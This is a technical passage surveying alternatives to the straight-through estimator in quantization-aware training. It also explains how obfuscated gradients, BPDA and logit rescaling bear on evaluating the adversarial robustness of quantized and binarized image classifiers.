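Picking the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$ would select each level with the right probability. The softmax turns that choice into a weighted mixture, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture is to a single level. With two levels whose noisy scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature has the same drawback as sharpening DSQ's curve. The slope rises from 0.25 to 2.5 where the scores are equal, but falls to nearly zero almost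 everywhere else. The method also needs a score and a random number for each level, or 16 of each for every 4-bit weight.

A popular variant of the Gumbel-Softmax makes the hard choice in the forward pass and uses the soft mixture only in the backward pass, which makes it a straight-through estimator. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes the whole family this way, with versions differing only in the smooth function that the backward pass differentiates. Wang and Bui note that the ordinary STE for categories can also have a temperature, which is typically left at 1.

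### Pulling the weights towards the levels

Proximal methods have no quantizer in the forward pass for most of training. ProxQuant, which Bai, Wang and Liberty introduced in 2018, takes an ordinary gradient step on an unrounded weight and then moves the weight a short distance towards its nearest level. The second step is the proximal operator of a penalty $R$ that is zero at the levels and grows with distance from them:

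$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{prox}_{\eta\lambda R}\big(w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)\big)$$

The strength $\lambda$ increases during training until every weight equals a quantization level. No surrogate is necessary, because the gradient of the full-precision loss is computed at the weight's actual value. But this gradient contains no information about how much rounding would increase the loss, and that information allowed QAT to recover in the earlier basin example.

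The result depends on how fast the pull increases. For example, the earlier weight starts at 0.62, with levels at multiples of 0.5, a target of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first gradient step adds 0.038. If the pull is 0.02 per step, the weight climbs past the threshold at 0.75 and ends at 1.0, the right level. If the pull is 0.06 from the start, the weight goes back to 0.5 and stays there.

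PARQ, a proximal method from 2025, also keeps a running sum of the updates, much like a latent weight. In the limit where the pull is strong enough to move each weight all the way to a level, the proximal step becomes rounding and PARQ becomes the STE training loop. Because PARQ has a convergence proof, this connection makes the STE look less ad hoc, but it also leaves proximal methods with less to improve on. PARQ's accuracy on image models was competitive with that of existing methods.

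### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding can replace the latent weights. It rounds a value to one of the two neighbouring levels at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the unrounded value. In the earlier example with levels at multiples of 0.5, ordinary rounding erased an update of 0.05 to a stored weight of 0.5. With stochastic rounding, the weight has a 10% chance of moving to 1.0, so the average change is still 0.05.

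Stochastic rounding adds noise. The standard deviation of that single update is 0.15, three times the update's size. Stochastic rounding also provides no slope for backpropagation, so a network that uses it in the forward pass still needs a surrogate. It is therefore more often used with the STE than instead of it. Song and colleagues list it among the techniques that stabilize training when the gradients are in low precision. That kind of training aims to make the backward pass more efficient too, whereas ordinary QAT keeps its gradients in high precision.

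### Shaped surrogates and the equivalence claim

The simplest alternative changes only the slope used in the backward pass, for example by making it large near the rounding thresholds and small elsewhere. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues count 15 such proposals in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* and argue that, for weights, most of them amount to the STE.

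Their argument starts from the fact that a latent weight affects the network only when it crosses a threshold. Between crossings, a surrogate slope $h(w)$ changes only how fast the weight moves. One can therefore relabel the positions between two thresholds so that the speed becomes uniform. With thresholds a distance $\Delta$ apart, the relabelling is

$$M(w) = w_b + \alpha \int_{w_b}^{w} \frac{ds}{h(s)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta}{\int_{w_-}^{w_+} ds/h(s)},$$

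where $w_b$ is any threshold and $w_-$ and $w_+$ are neighbouring ones. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the thresholds in place. A gradient step changes $w$ by $-\eta\, h(w)\, \partial L/\partial \hat{w}$. The slope of $M$ is $\alpha/h(w)$, so $M(w)$ changes by approximately $-\alpha\eta\, \partial L/\partial \hat{w}$. This is an STE step with learning rate $\alpha\eta$.

Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and the surrogate slope is 0.5 in the lower half and 2 in the upper half. Then $\alpha = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, and a weight at 0.25 corresponds to an STE weight at 0.4. With a constant gradient of −1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight at 0.25 takes 50 steps to reach 0.5 and 25 more to reach 1. The STE weight moves 0.008 per step, so it covers the remaining 0.6 in the same 75 steps.

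Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by a running average of the size of recent gradients. If a factor multiplying the gradients changes slowly, it cancels out, so with Adam the equivalence holds without changing the learning rate or the initial weights.

The theorem requires the slope to stay above zero, to vary smoothly and to repeat the same pattern on every level. The learning rate must be small because each step adds an error proportional to the square of the learning rate. The two networks' weights must also keep rounding to the same values. Once the rounded weights differ, so do the gradients, and the gap between the networks can widen. The theorem covers only weights, not activations. The slope at an activation affects how much of each example's gradient reaches the earlier layers, and changing the initial weights cannot undo that.

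Schoenbauer and colleagues tested the claim with 2-bit weights and a tanh-shaped surrogate. On a small MNIST network trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, 98.3% of the rounded weights agreed with those of the adjusted STE network at the end of training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 68.9% agreed, but just raising the learning rate by 1% had a comparable effect, leaving 75.6% in agreement. Without the adjustment, 67.5% agreed, so at this size the experiment offers little evidence that the adjustment matters. It better supports the practical conclusion that the surrogate does not improve accuracy. On ImageNet, the STE reached 69.8% accuracy and the tanh-shaped surrogate 68.8%. With Adam, they reached 70.0% and 69.4%.

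In the bachelor's thesis *Training Strategies for Binary/Ternary Neural Networks*, Kiemes (2026) compared eleven surrogates by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, quantizing only the weights. Average accuracy ranged from 90.88% to 91.23% with three-level weights and from 89.95% to 90.35% with two-level weights, and no surrogate differed significantly from the identity. Removing batch normalization lowered accuracy by up to 8.66 points. Yin and colleagues had found gaps of up to 40 points between surrogates on the same architecture, but they quantized activations. The two results are consistent if the choice of slope matters mainly for activations, as the limits of the theorem suggest.

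### Reported gains at 2 and 3 bits

Chen and colleagues claim that a better surrogate does help with low-bit weights. They derive StableQAT's slope by rotating the staircase 45 degrees, which turns it into a zigzag wave, keeping the first term of the wave's Fourier series and rotating back. With the step size scaled to 1, so that $x_q$ is the integer nearest to $x$, the slope is

$$g = \frac{1 - c}{1 + c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2}\,\pi A\, \cos\big(\pi x_q + \pi x\big).$$

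Setting $A = 0$ gives the STE. At the default $A = 0.21$, the slope is 0.03 at a quantization level and rises to 1 at the thresholds, so weights near a threshold get nearly the full gradient and those near a level get very little. The slope stays bounded, unlike DSQ's, and training takes no longer than with the STE.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 models with rounded weights. The STE baseline was ParetoQ, a recent QAT method for low precision. Scores are average accuracies on eight benchmarks. The 16-bit models scored 60.45 (1B) and 68.46 (3B).

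| Model | Bits | Training tokens | Learning rate | STE | DSQ | StableQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4 | 10 billion | 0.00001 | 57.24 | 56.49 | 57.87 |
| 1B | 4 | 20 billion | 0.0001 | 60.96 | 61.07 | 61.24 |
| 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.00001 | 38.92 | 38.30 | 45.18 |
| 1B | 3 | 20 billion | 0.0002 | 59.57 | 57.42 | 60.12 |
| 1B | 2 | 30 billion | 0.0001 | 57.29 | 56.39 | 58.08 |
| 3B | 4 | 20 billion | 0.0001 | 66.81 | 64.48 | 67.15 |
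| 3B | 3 | 20 billion | 0.0001 | 66.50 | 64.52 | 66.90 |
| 3B | 2 | 30 billion | 0.0001 | 61.69 | 63.78 | 63.05 |

StableQAT's headline gain of 6.88 points is over DSQ. Its largest gain over the STE, 6.26 points, comes from the short 3-bit run at a low learning rate. In that run, the STE model barely improved on a model rounded without training, which scored 33.81. Doubling the data and raising the learning rate twentyfold improved the STE model's score by more than 20 points and cut StableQAT's lead to 0.55. In the longer runs, StableQAT leads the STE by 0.3 to 0.6 points at 3 and 4 bits and by 0.8 to 1.4 at 2 bits. DSQ scored highest on the 2-bit 3B model.

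Chen and colleagues ran the baselines from their official code with the recommended settings, and within each row of the table every method has the same budget and learning rate. The comparison is reasonable, but the methods were not equally tuned, because Chen and colleagues chose $A$ after testing a range of values and the methods in a row do not each get their own best learning rate. StableQAT's slope is positive, bounded and the same on every level, so the equivalence theorem applies to it when the levels are fixed. By the formula for $\alpha$, StableQAT under plain gradient descent corresponds to the STE with about a ninth of the learning rate, and under Adam the two should train almost identically at small learning rates. The small gaps in the longer runs roughly fit this, but the large gap in the short run does not. Chen and colleagues also found that StableQAT's results varied least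 across seeds and learning rates, which may be its more useful advantage.

Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, keeps the STE and changes what the optimizer does with its gradients. Q-MINO stores the last few smoothed STE gradients $\bar{g}_j$, together with the rounded weights $z_j$ at which it computed them. At step $k$ it looks for the weighted average $d = \sum_j a_j \bar{g}_j$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j\, \frac{\|z_j - z_k\|^2}{\|z_k\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

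and then moves the latent weights against $d$. The first term favours averages in which conflicting gradients cancel, and the second discounts gradients from points where the rounded weights were different. A constraint, $d \cdot \bar{g}_k \geq \rho\,\|\bar{g}_k\|^2$, keeps the step aligned with the current gradient. For a single weight that oscillates between gradients of −0.3 and +0.2, the first term alone would cancel them completely. With $\rho = 0.15$, the constraint leaves a step of at least 0.03 when the current gradient is +0.2.

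On a small CIFAR-10 network, this did not improve on the best STE baseline at any precision.

| Bits | Gradient descent with STE | Adam with STE | Q-MINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.53% | 83.79% | 76.63% |
| 4 | 80.49% | 83.32% | 75.06% |
| 2 | 68.76% | 76.09% | 74.55% |

Li emphasizes that Q-MINO loses only 2.08 points between 8 and 2 bits, but it loses little because it starts 7 points behind Adam.

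### What a replacement would have to offer

The STE adds no randomness, no schedule and almost no computation, which matters a great deal at the scale of DeepSeek-V4. Converting the 4-bit weights to 8 bits for computation lost no information, so the STE let DeepSeek reuse its existing 8-bit training software without modification. Q-MINO with a history of four steps would have to store eight extra numbers per parameter, or nearly 13 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

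Replacing the STE improves accuracy only slightly at 4 bits, where StableQAT led it by about 0.3 points in the longer runs. The case for replacing it is strongest at 2 bits, where both StableQAT and DSQ beat it by more than a point on the 3B model. Even there, changing the training objective may improve accuracy more than changing the slope. On AceReason at 4 bits, distillation scored almost 16 points higher than ordinary QAT.

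## What are obfuscated gradients, and does the estimator cause or remove them?

The exact input gradient of a fully quantized network is zero, so an attack that relies on it will fail even if the network is vulnerable, and an evaluation based on that attack can't show that the network is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found similar mistakes in the evaluations of several published defences. One of the attacks they built in response, in its simplest form, applies the STE to the input.

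Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. Athalye and colleagues distinguish them from masking that a network learns in training, such as gradients that point the wrong way. Rounding is built into quantized networks and can have the same effect, even though most of these networks are not meant as defences.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because the model contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable operation, such as rounding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a thought experiment in which an undefended network's logits are rounded extremely finely. Every gradient becomes zero or undefined, but the network is essentially as easy to fool as before.

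Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network, such as random rounding, or in a transformation of its input. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network with randomly rounded weights in one layer, and attributes its success against iterative attacks to the attacker facing a different model at every step. An attacker can counter the randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. Against one defence that randomly switched off activations, Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step.

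Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when backpropagation multiplies a long chain of derivatives, as in a defence that runs a second network repeatedly to clean up the image. The attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The gradient can also vanish in the loss. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, which is −0.00005 when the network gives that class a probability of 0.99995. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) describes this saturation as a cause of vanishing gradients in BNNs. A full-precision network with large logits can have the same problem, because the saturation does not depend on the derivative of rounding.

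### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. Iterative attacks are stronger, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more, so the gradient must be misleading.
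- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 or more random points is a crude search, and a working gradient should beat it.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase success. The larger limit permits everything that the smaller one did, so a significant increase should help.

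These signs don't catch every case. If the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM and PGD both fail, so the one-step attack doesn't outperform the iterative one. A random starting point can hide the last sign, because a larger perturbation limit also allows more noise, and enough noise will eventually change some predictions. The comparison with black-box attacks depends on which one the evaluator chooses. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

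### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack, within a perturbation limit for which the defence claimed security. Limits are in the max-norm except where marked $\ell_2$, a norm that measures the overall size of the change.

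| Defence | Data | Gradient problem | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
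| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues report that their attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients and partially defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN. The two defences without obfuscated gradients trained the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks could not reduce accuracy below what the defences' papers had claimed.

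A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so one successful attack is enough to refute a defence. An attack can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. The 55% for Defense-GAN is the accuracy that remained after the best attack Athalye and colleagues found, and a better attack might lower it.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Their remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose that layer $f^i$ of a network has no useful derivative.

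1. Choose a differentiable function $g$ that gives roughly the same outputs as $f^i$.
2. Run the model forward unchanged, with $f^i$ in place, and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to the input, using the derivative of $g$ at that layer instead of the derivative of $f^i$.
4. Change the input by one attack step in the resulting direction, and return to step 2.

If the layer is a quantizer $Q$ applied to the image, the obvious choice is $g(x) = x$. Writing $f$ for the rest of the network including the loss,

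$$\nabla_x f(Q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = Q(x)}.$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. The unrounded image accumulates small updates until it crosses a rounding threshold, as the latent weight does in QAT. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that this method is the STE. They found that slightly inaccurate gradients were still good enough to construct adversarial examples, though the attack often needed more steps.

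Take a classifier with two inputs that computes

$$\text{score} = Q(x_1) - 2\,Q(x_2) + 0.1,$$

where $Q$ rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.25. A positive score means class A and a negative one class B. The input (0.60, 0.30) rounds to (0.50, 0.25), so the score is +0.1. The nearest rounding thresholds are 0.625 and 0.375, so a very small change to either input has no effect. The exact gradient is (0, 0), and PGD doesn't move.

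The STE gradient is (1, −2), so the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ in steps of 0.02. The first three steps leave the score at +0.1. The fourth brings the input to (0.52, 0.38), which rounds to (0.50, 0.50), so the score falls to −0.4 and the prediction changes to class B. Only the change in $x_2$ affected the score, since $x_1$ still rounds to 0.50.

The example also shows why the substitution belongs only in the backward pass. If the attacker removed the rounding from the forward pass too, the score would be $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1$. This score also starts at +0.1, but it turns negative after a change of 0.034 in each input. At that point, (0.566, 0.334), the real classifier still rounds to (0.50, 0.25) and predicts class A, so the attacker has fooled only the model without rounding. In a deep network, a smooth forward pass also gives later layers values that they would never receive in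 use, so even the gradient is for the wrong model. When Athalye and colleagues made the substitution in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

A failed attack can also mean the model really is robust. With a limit of 0.07, no perturbation can flip the rounded classifier at (0.60, 0.30), because $x_2$ can't reach 0.375 and the only possible jump in $x_1$ would raise the score. The unrounded classifier is vulnerable at half that limit, so rounding protects this input. But rounding makes other inputs more vulnerable, such as (0.74, 0.37), where the unrounded score is again +0.1 but raising $x_2$ by 0.006 flips the rounded classifier.

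A black-box attacker can find the same direction without derivatives if the trial changes are large enough. Moving each input of the original example up and down by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. Changes of 0.1 give (1.25, −2.5), which is parallel to the STE gradient. The size of the trial change explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues write in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that non-differentiable input transformations block finite-difference attacks because a small change is unlikely to alter the output. Tramèr and colleagues expect finite differences to work in their thought experiment, where the rounding is so fine that almost any practical change crosses a threshold.

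### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that deliberately discretizes the input. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

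Plain gradient descent cannot search over these discrete codes, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that can, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). They used it to test the network and to generate adversarial examples for training. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack, up from the previous best of 50.00%.

In their own results, a black-box attack was stronger than a white-box one, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, compared with roughly 80% under the white-box attack, LS-PGA.

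Athalye and colleagues then attacked the encoding with BPDA. For a pixel value $x$ and $l$ levels, their substitute for the $k$-th entry is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

Rounding this up to a whole number gives the thermometer code. (Their paper says to round down, evidently a slip, since that would turn 0.66 into ten zeros.) The substitute is crude. For a pixel at 0.66 it has slope 1 for the six entries that are already 1 and slope 0 for the other four. A small increase in the pixel could only switch on the seventh entry, which the substitute ignores. It still defeated the defence at a limit of 0.031:

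| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| With adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable benefit, and BPDA cut accuracy to 1% at half the limit. With adversarial training, the network kept 30% accuracy, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and so did not learn to resist a stronger one. A misleading gradient therefore harmed the defence as well as its evaluation.

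Reducing the bit depth of an image is a more direct case, because the defence is a quantizer on the input. Athalye and colleagues broke it by replacing the quantizer with the identity in the backward pass. Weng and colleagues studied it with CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be before an adversarial example can exist. With BPDA gradients, reducing ImageNet images from 8 to 3 bits per colour channel lowered the average score of a 121-layer network by 22% to 28%, depending on the target class. This is evidence against any gain in robustness, but the score is less trustworthy here than usual because its theory assumes that the output changes continuously with the input, and quantization makes it jump.

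### Does the STE remove the problem?

The quantizer shatters the gradient of a finished network. The STE cannot, because the network gives the same outputs whatever backward rule an attacker uses. But the way the software implements rounding can change the robustness an evaluator measures. If the model still contains the stop-gradient expression from QAT, ordinary PGD code automatically uses the STE. If the model runs with plain rounding instead, the same code gets a gradient of zero, and the model may appear highly robust.

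Researchers disagree about how much of the problem the STE removes. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) evaluated networks with quantized activations in *Defensive Quantization* and write that using the STE "also eliminates the obfuscated gradient problem". The STE does remove the obfuscation caused by the quantizer's zero derivative, but experiments are needed to determine whether the substitute gradient is good enough to find most of the adversarial examples.

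The opposing view is that an inaccurate surrogate can leave some of the obfuscation in place. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that for a BNN the substitute gradient "may not be indicative of the correct ascent direction". When they varied one input of a small BNN with three hidden layers, its outputs behaved very differently from those of a network that used a clipped identity in place of the sign function. However, BPDA never uses the smooth network's outputs, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the quality of a BPDA gradient. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* also suggests that plain BNNs may have two kinds of masking, one from large logits and one from discontinuous gradients, and calls the second "less easily overcome".

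The surrogate is likely to be worse inside a BNN than at the input. The identity is wrong by at most 0.2% of the pixel range on an 8-bit image, but it can be wrong by half the output range for a sign function, and this error recurs in every layer. The clipped STE also gives no gradient for a unit whose input is 1.5, even if an attacker could flip the unit by shifting that input by 2.

Gupta and Ajanthan rule out shattered gradients in BNNs because BNNs can be trained from scratch. That argument is incomplete because successful training shows only that the substitute gradient is useful for weights, averaged over many images and updates, while an attack needs a useful gradient for the pixels of one particular image.

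A nonzero gradient isn't necessarily useful either. Tramèr and colleagues examined k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump at some points. The gradients between jumps are ordinary, but they don't reflect the jumps, which dominate over larger distances. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image gave the attack a useful direction. Accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it.

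Other faults in an attack can be mistaken for a bad surrogate gradient. EMPIR, a defence that combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones, already had a BPDA-style gradient in its code, and it kept 13.5% accuracy in its own evaluation at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues also used substitute gradients, but they attacked the average of the three networks' class probabilities and took 100 steps instead of 40. They reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller limit of 0.031.

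If the STE removes the obfuscation, an STE attack with enough steps and restarts should show none of the five warning signs. On images where that attack fails, transfer attacks, decision-based attacks and exact search should rarely succeed within the same perturbation limit. Changing the surrogate should have little effect on the attack's success rate.

If the surrogate leaves part of the obfuscation in place, those other methods should find many adversarial examples that the STE attack missed. This alone would not identify the cause, because a saturated loss would produce the same gap. The evaluator has to change one part of the attack at a time:

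| Change to the attack | What stays fixed | Cause indicated if the attack improves |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the exact gradient with the STE | Loss, steps | The quantizer's zero derivative |
| Replace the STE with a better surrogate | Loss, steps | Inaccuracy of the STE |
| Rescale the logits before the softmax | STE, steps | Saturation of the loss |

Rescaling by a positive factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so an adversarial example found this way also fools the original classifier.

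## Why did binarized networks look robust to attack?

Early tests suggested that binarizing a network makes it much harder to attack. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when attackers rescaled the logits. Rescaling does not change the network's predictions or how an attack differentiates its quantizers, so the apparent robustness came mainly from a saturated loss rather than the straight-through estimator.

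### The first tests

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. In the binary versions, the hidden layers rounded weights and activations to −1 or +1, and the backward pass used the STE. The first layer kept full-precision weights and activations in every version. A weight of ±1 is much larger than a typical full-precision weight, so binary layers produce larger sums. To compensate, one version multiplied the output of each hidden layer by a learned number on the order of 0.01.

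The table shows results for the largest networks, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For the transfer attack, Galloway and colleagues trained a small substitute network to imitate the target's predictions, starting from 150 images, and then applied FGSM to the substitute.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
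| Plain binary | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

Binarization raised accuracy under FGSM from 17% to 78%. But the scaled network, which has the same sign functions and the same STE, kept only 16%. The plain binary network also lost more accuracy to an attack computed on a different model than to one that used its own gradients, which is a warning sign of masking. The other two networks lost more to the attack that used their own gradients, as is normal.

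Two further results fit this reading. The plain binary network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 59% to 78% as its first layer grew from 64 to 256 filters, while the full-precision network's fell from 22% to 17%. A wider binary layer adds up more terms of size 1, so its outputs grow. Training on FGSM examples for the last five epochs raised the full-precision network's accuracy from 17% to 70% but lowered the plain binary network's from 78% to 58%. Galloway and colleagues suspect that this training came too late, when few binary weights were still changing sign. That could explain why the binary network didn't improve, but it less obviously explains why its accuracy fell by 20 points.

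The paper addresses part of the problem by attributing the plain network's result to masking and testing scaled networks to avoid it. After training against PGD, the largest scaled network had 85.6% accuracy under FGSM and its full-precision counterpart had 85%, so binary networks can learn to resist this attack about as well as full-precision ones. The paper still presents improved robustness to some attacks as a benefit of very low precision.

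### Randomly rounded weights

Galloway and colleagues also tested another network, which drew the binary weights of its third convolutional layer at random on every forward pass. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. They reported that after 100 iterations, the narrowest version of the random network had 71% accuracy, while the best full-precision network had 1.8%.

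This is a case of stochastic gradients and has little to do with the STE or the size of the logits. The standard countermeasure is to average the gradient over many draws before each step, but Galloway and colleagues report no attack that does this. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 iterations cut accuracy from 71% to 38%, as one would expect if a longer attack gradually averages out the noise.

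The transfer attack is a better measure of the network's robustness because it doesn't use the random gradients. Among the largest networks trained against PGD, the random one kept 77.9% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for the scaled binary network and 96.7% for full precision. The randomness therefore hindered the attacker's search without making the network harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues did not include this network among the nine defences they examined in their work on obfuscated gradients, though later accounts sometimes treat that work as settling the matter.

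### How a confident network hides its gradient

To see how large logits can defeat an attack, split the input gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $y$ is the label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Their difference is the error signal. The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel. A quantizer's zero derivative, or an inaccurate substitute for it, affects $J$, while saturation affects only the error signal.

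With two classes, let $g$ be the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other. Both entries of the error signal then have size

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

A logit gap of 5 leaves an error of 0.0067, and a gap of 20 leaves an error of 0.000000002. Galloway and colleagues' 64-filter plain binary network had logits about four times as large as those of the scaled or full-precision networks, enough to widen a gap of 5 to 20.

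In their max-norm form, FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop them, but one that rounds to zero does. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.00000006 less than 1, so at a logit gap of 20 the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and its entry in the error signal becomes zero. The other entry stays nonzero until the gap reaches roughly 90 to 100, depending on the hardware. Beyond that, the whole gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the input. For one digit that Galloway and colleagues plotted, the plain binary network's logits rose to about 140, while the full-precision network's stayed below about 40.

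Galloway and colleagues ask why masking should hurt an attack so much more than it hurts training. Saturation could explain the difference. A network learns mostly from examples it gets wrong or is unsure about, where the error signal is large. An attack starts from an image the network classifies correctly, often with great confidence, where the error signal is smallest.

A network can look robust in this way without a quantizer. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) examined a proposed defence that pushes the activations of an ordinary network to extreme values. In their version with sigmoid units, the input gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. In a version with ReLU units, the softmax had saturated, and FGSM left accuracy at 98.0%. When they computed the gradient with the last layer scaled down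 and applied the resulting perturbation to the original network, accuracy fell to 8.4%.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, produces large logits in a similar way. Training divides the logits by a large constant, the softmax temperature, so the network learns bigger logits to compensate. The finished network runs without the division, so the softmax saturates. An attacker can avoid the saturation by using the logits directly, as Weng and colleagues note. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that a high temperature during training gives "enormous robustness" against gradient attacks. Given this history, this claim needs to be tested with rescaled logits.

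Very small gradients can also be common in networks not designed to resist attacks. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in an ordinary full-precision network for CIFAR-10, 59% of test images had gradients with a length below 0.00000001. For ImageNet, the share was only 0.11%.

### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan tested whether saturation explains the robustness of binary networks. They trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with full precision, with binary weights only, and with binary weights and activations. Their PGD attack took 20 steps from a random start and could change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

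They first looked for signs of masking in the binary networks and found two. More attack steps did not make the attack more successful, and perturbations computed on a full-precision network worked better than those computed from the binary network's own gradients. A larger perturbation limit did make the attack more successful, which would normally be evidence against masking, but they attributed this to the random starting point.

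Their remedy is to multiply the logits by a positive number $\beta$ before the softmax. Every prediction stays the same, but the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L_\beta = \beta\, J^\top \big(p(\beta) - y\big).$$

The gradient vanishes if $\beta$ is too large, because the error signal vanishes, or too close to zero, because the gradient is multiplied by $\beta$. The best value therefore lies in between. For two classes with a gap of 20, setting $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the gap to 2 and raises the error signal to 0.119. Even after multiplication by 0.1, the gradient is almost six million times as large as before.

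Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose the scale. Network Jacobian Scaling starts from the singular values of $J$, which measure how strongly the network stretches a small change to the input in different directions. It sets $\beta$ to the inverse of their average, estimated on 100 test images. If the network is still too confident, a second rule limits $\beta$ to

$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

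where $d$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. This keeps the correct class's probability at least $\rho$ below 1. They used $\rho = 0.01$, which for the two-class example means a $\beta$ below 0.23.

Hessian Norm Scaling needs no such threshold. It searches for the $\beta$ at which the gradient changes fastest as the input changes, which rules out very small and very large values. With two classes and logits that are locally linear in the input, the quantity to maximize is proportional to $\beta^2 p_1 p_2$. It peaks when the scaled gap is about 2.4, so the best $\beta$ for a gap of 20 is 0.12, which gives the correct class a probability of about 92%. The search runs once per image. A one-step attack took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with Hessian Norm Scaling.

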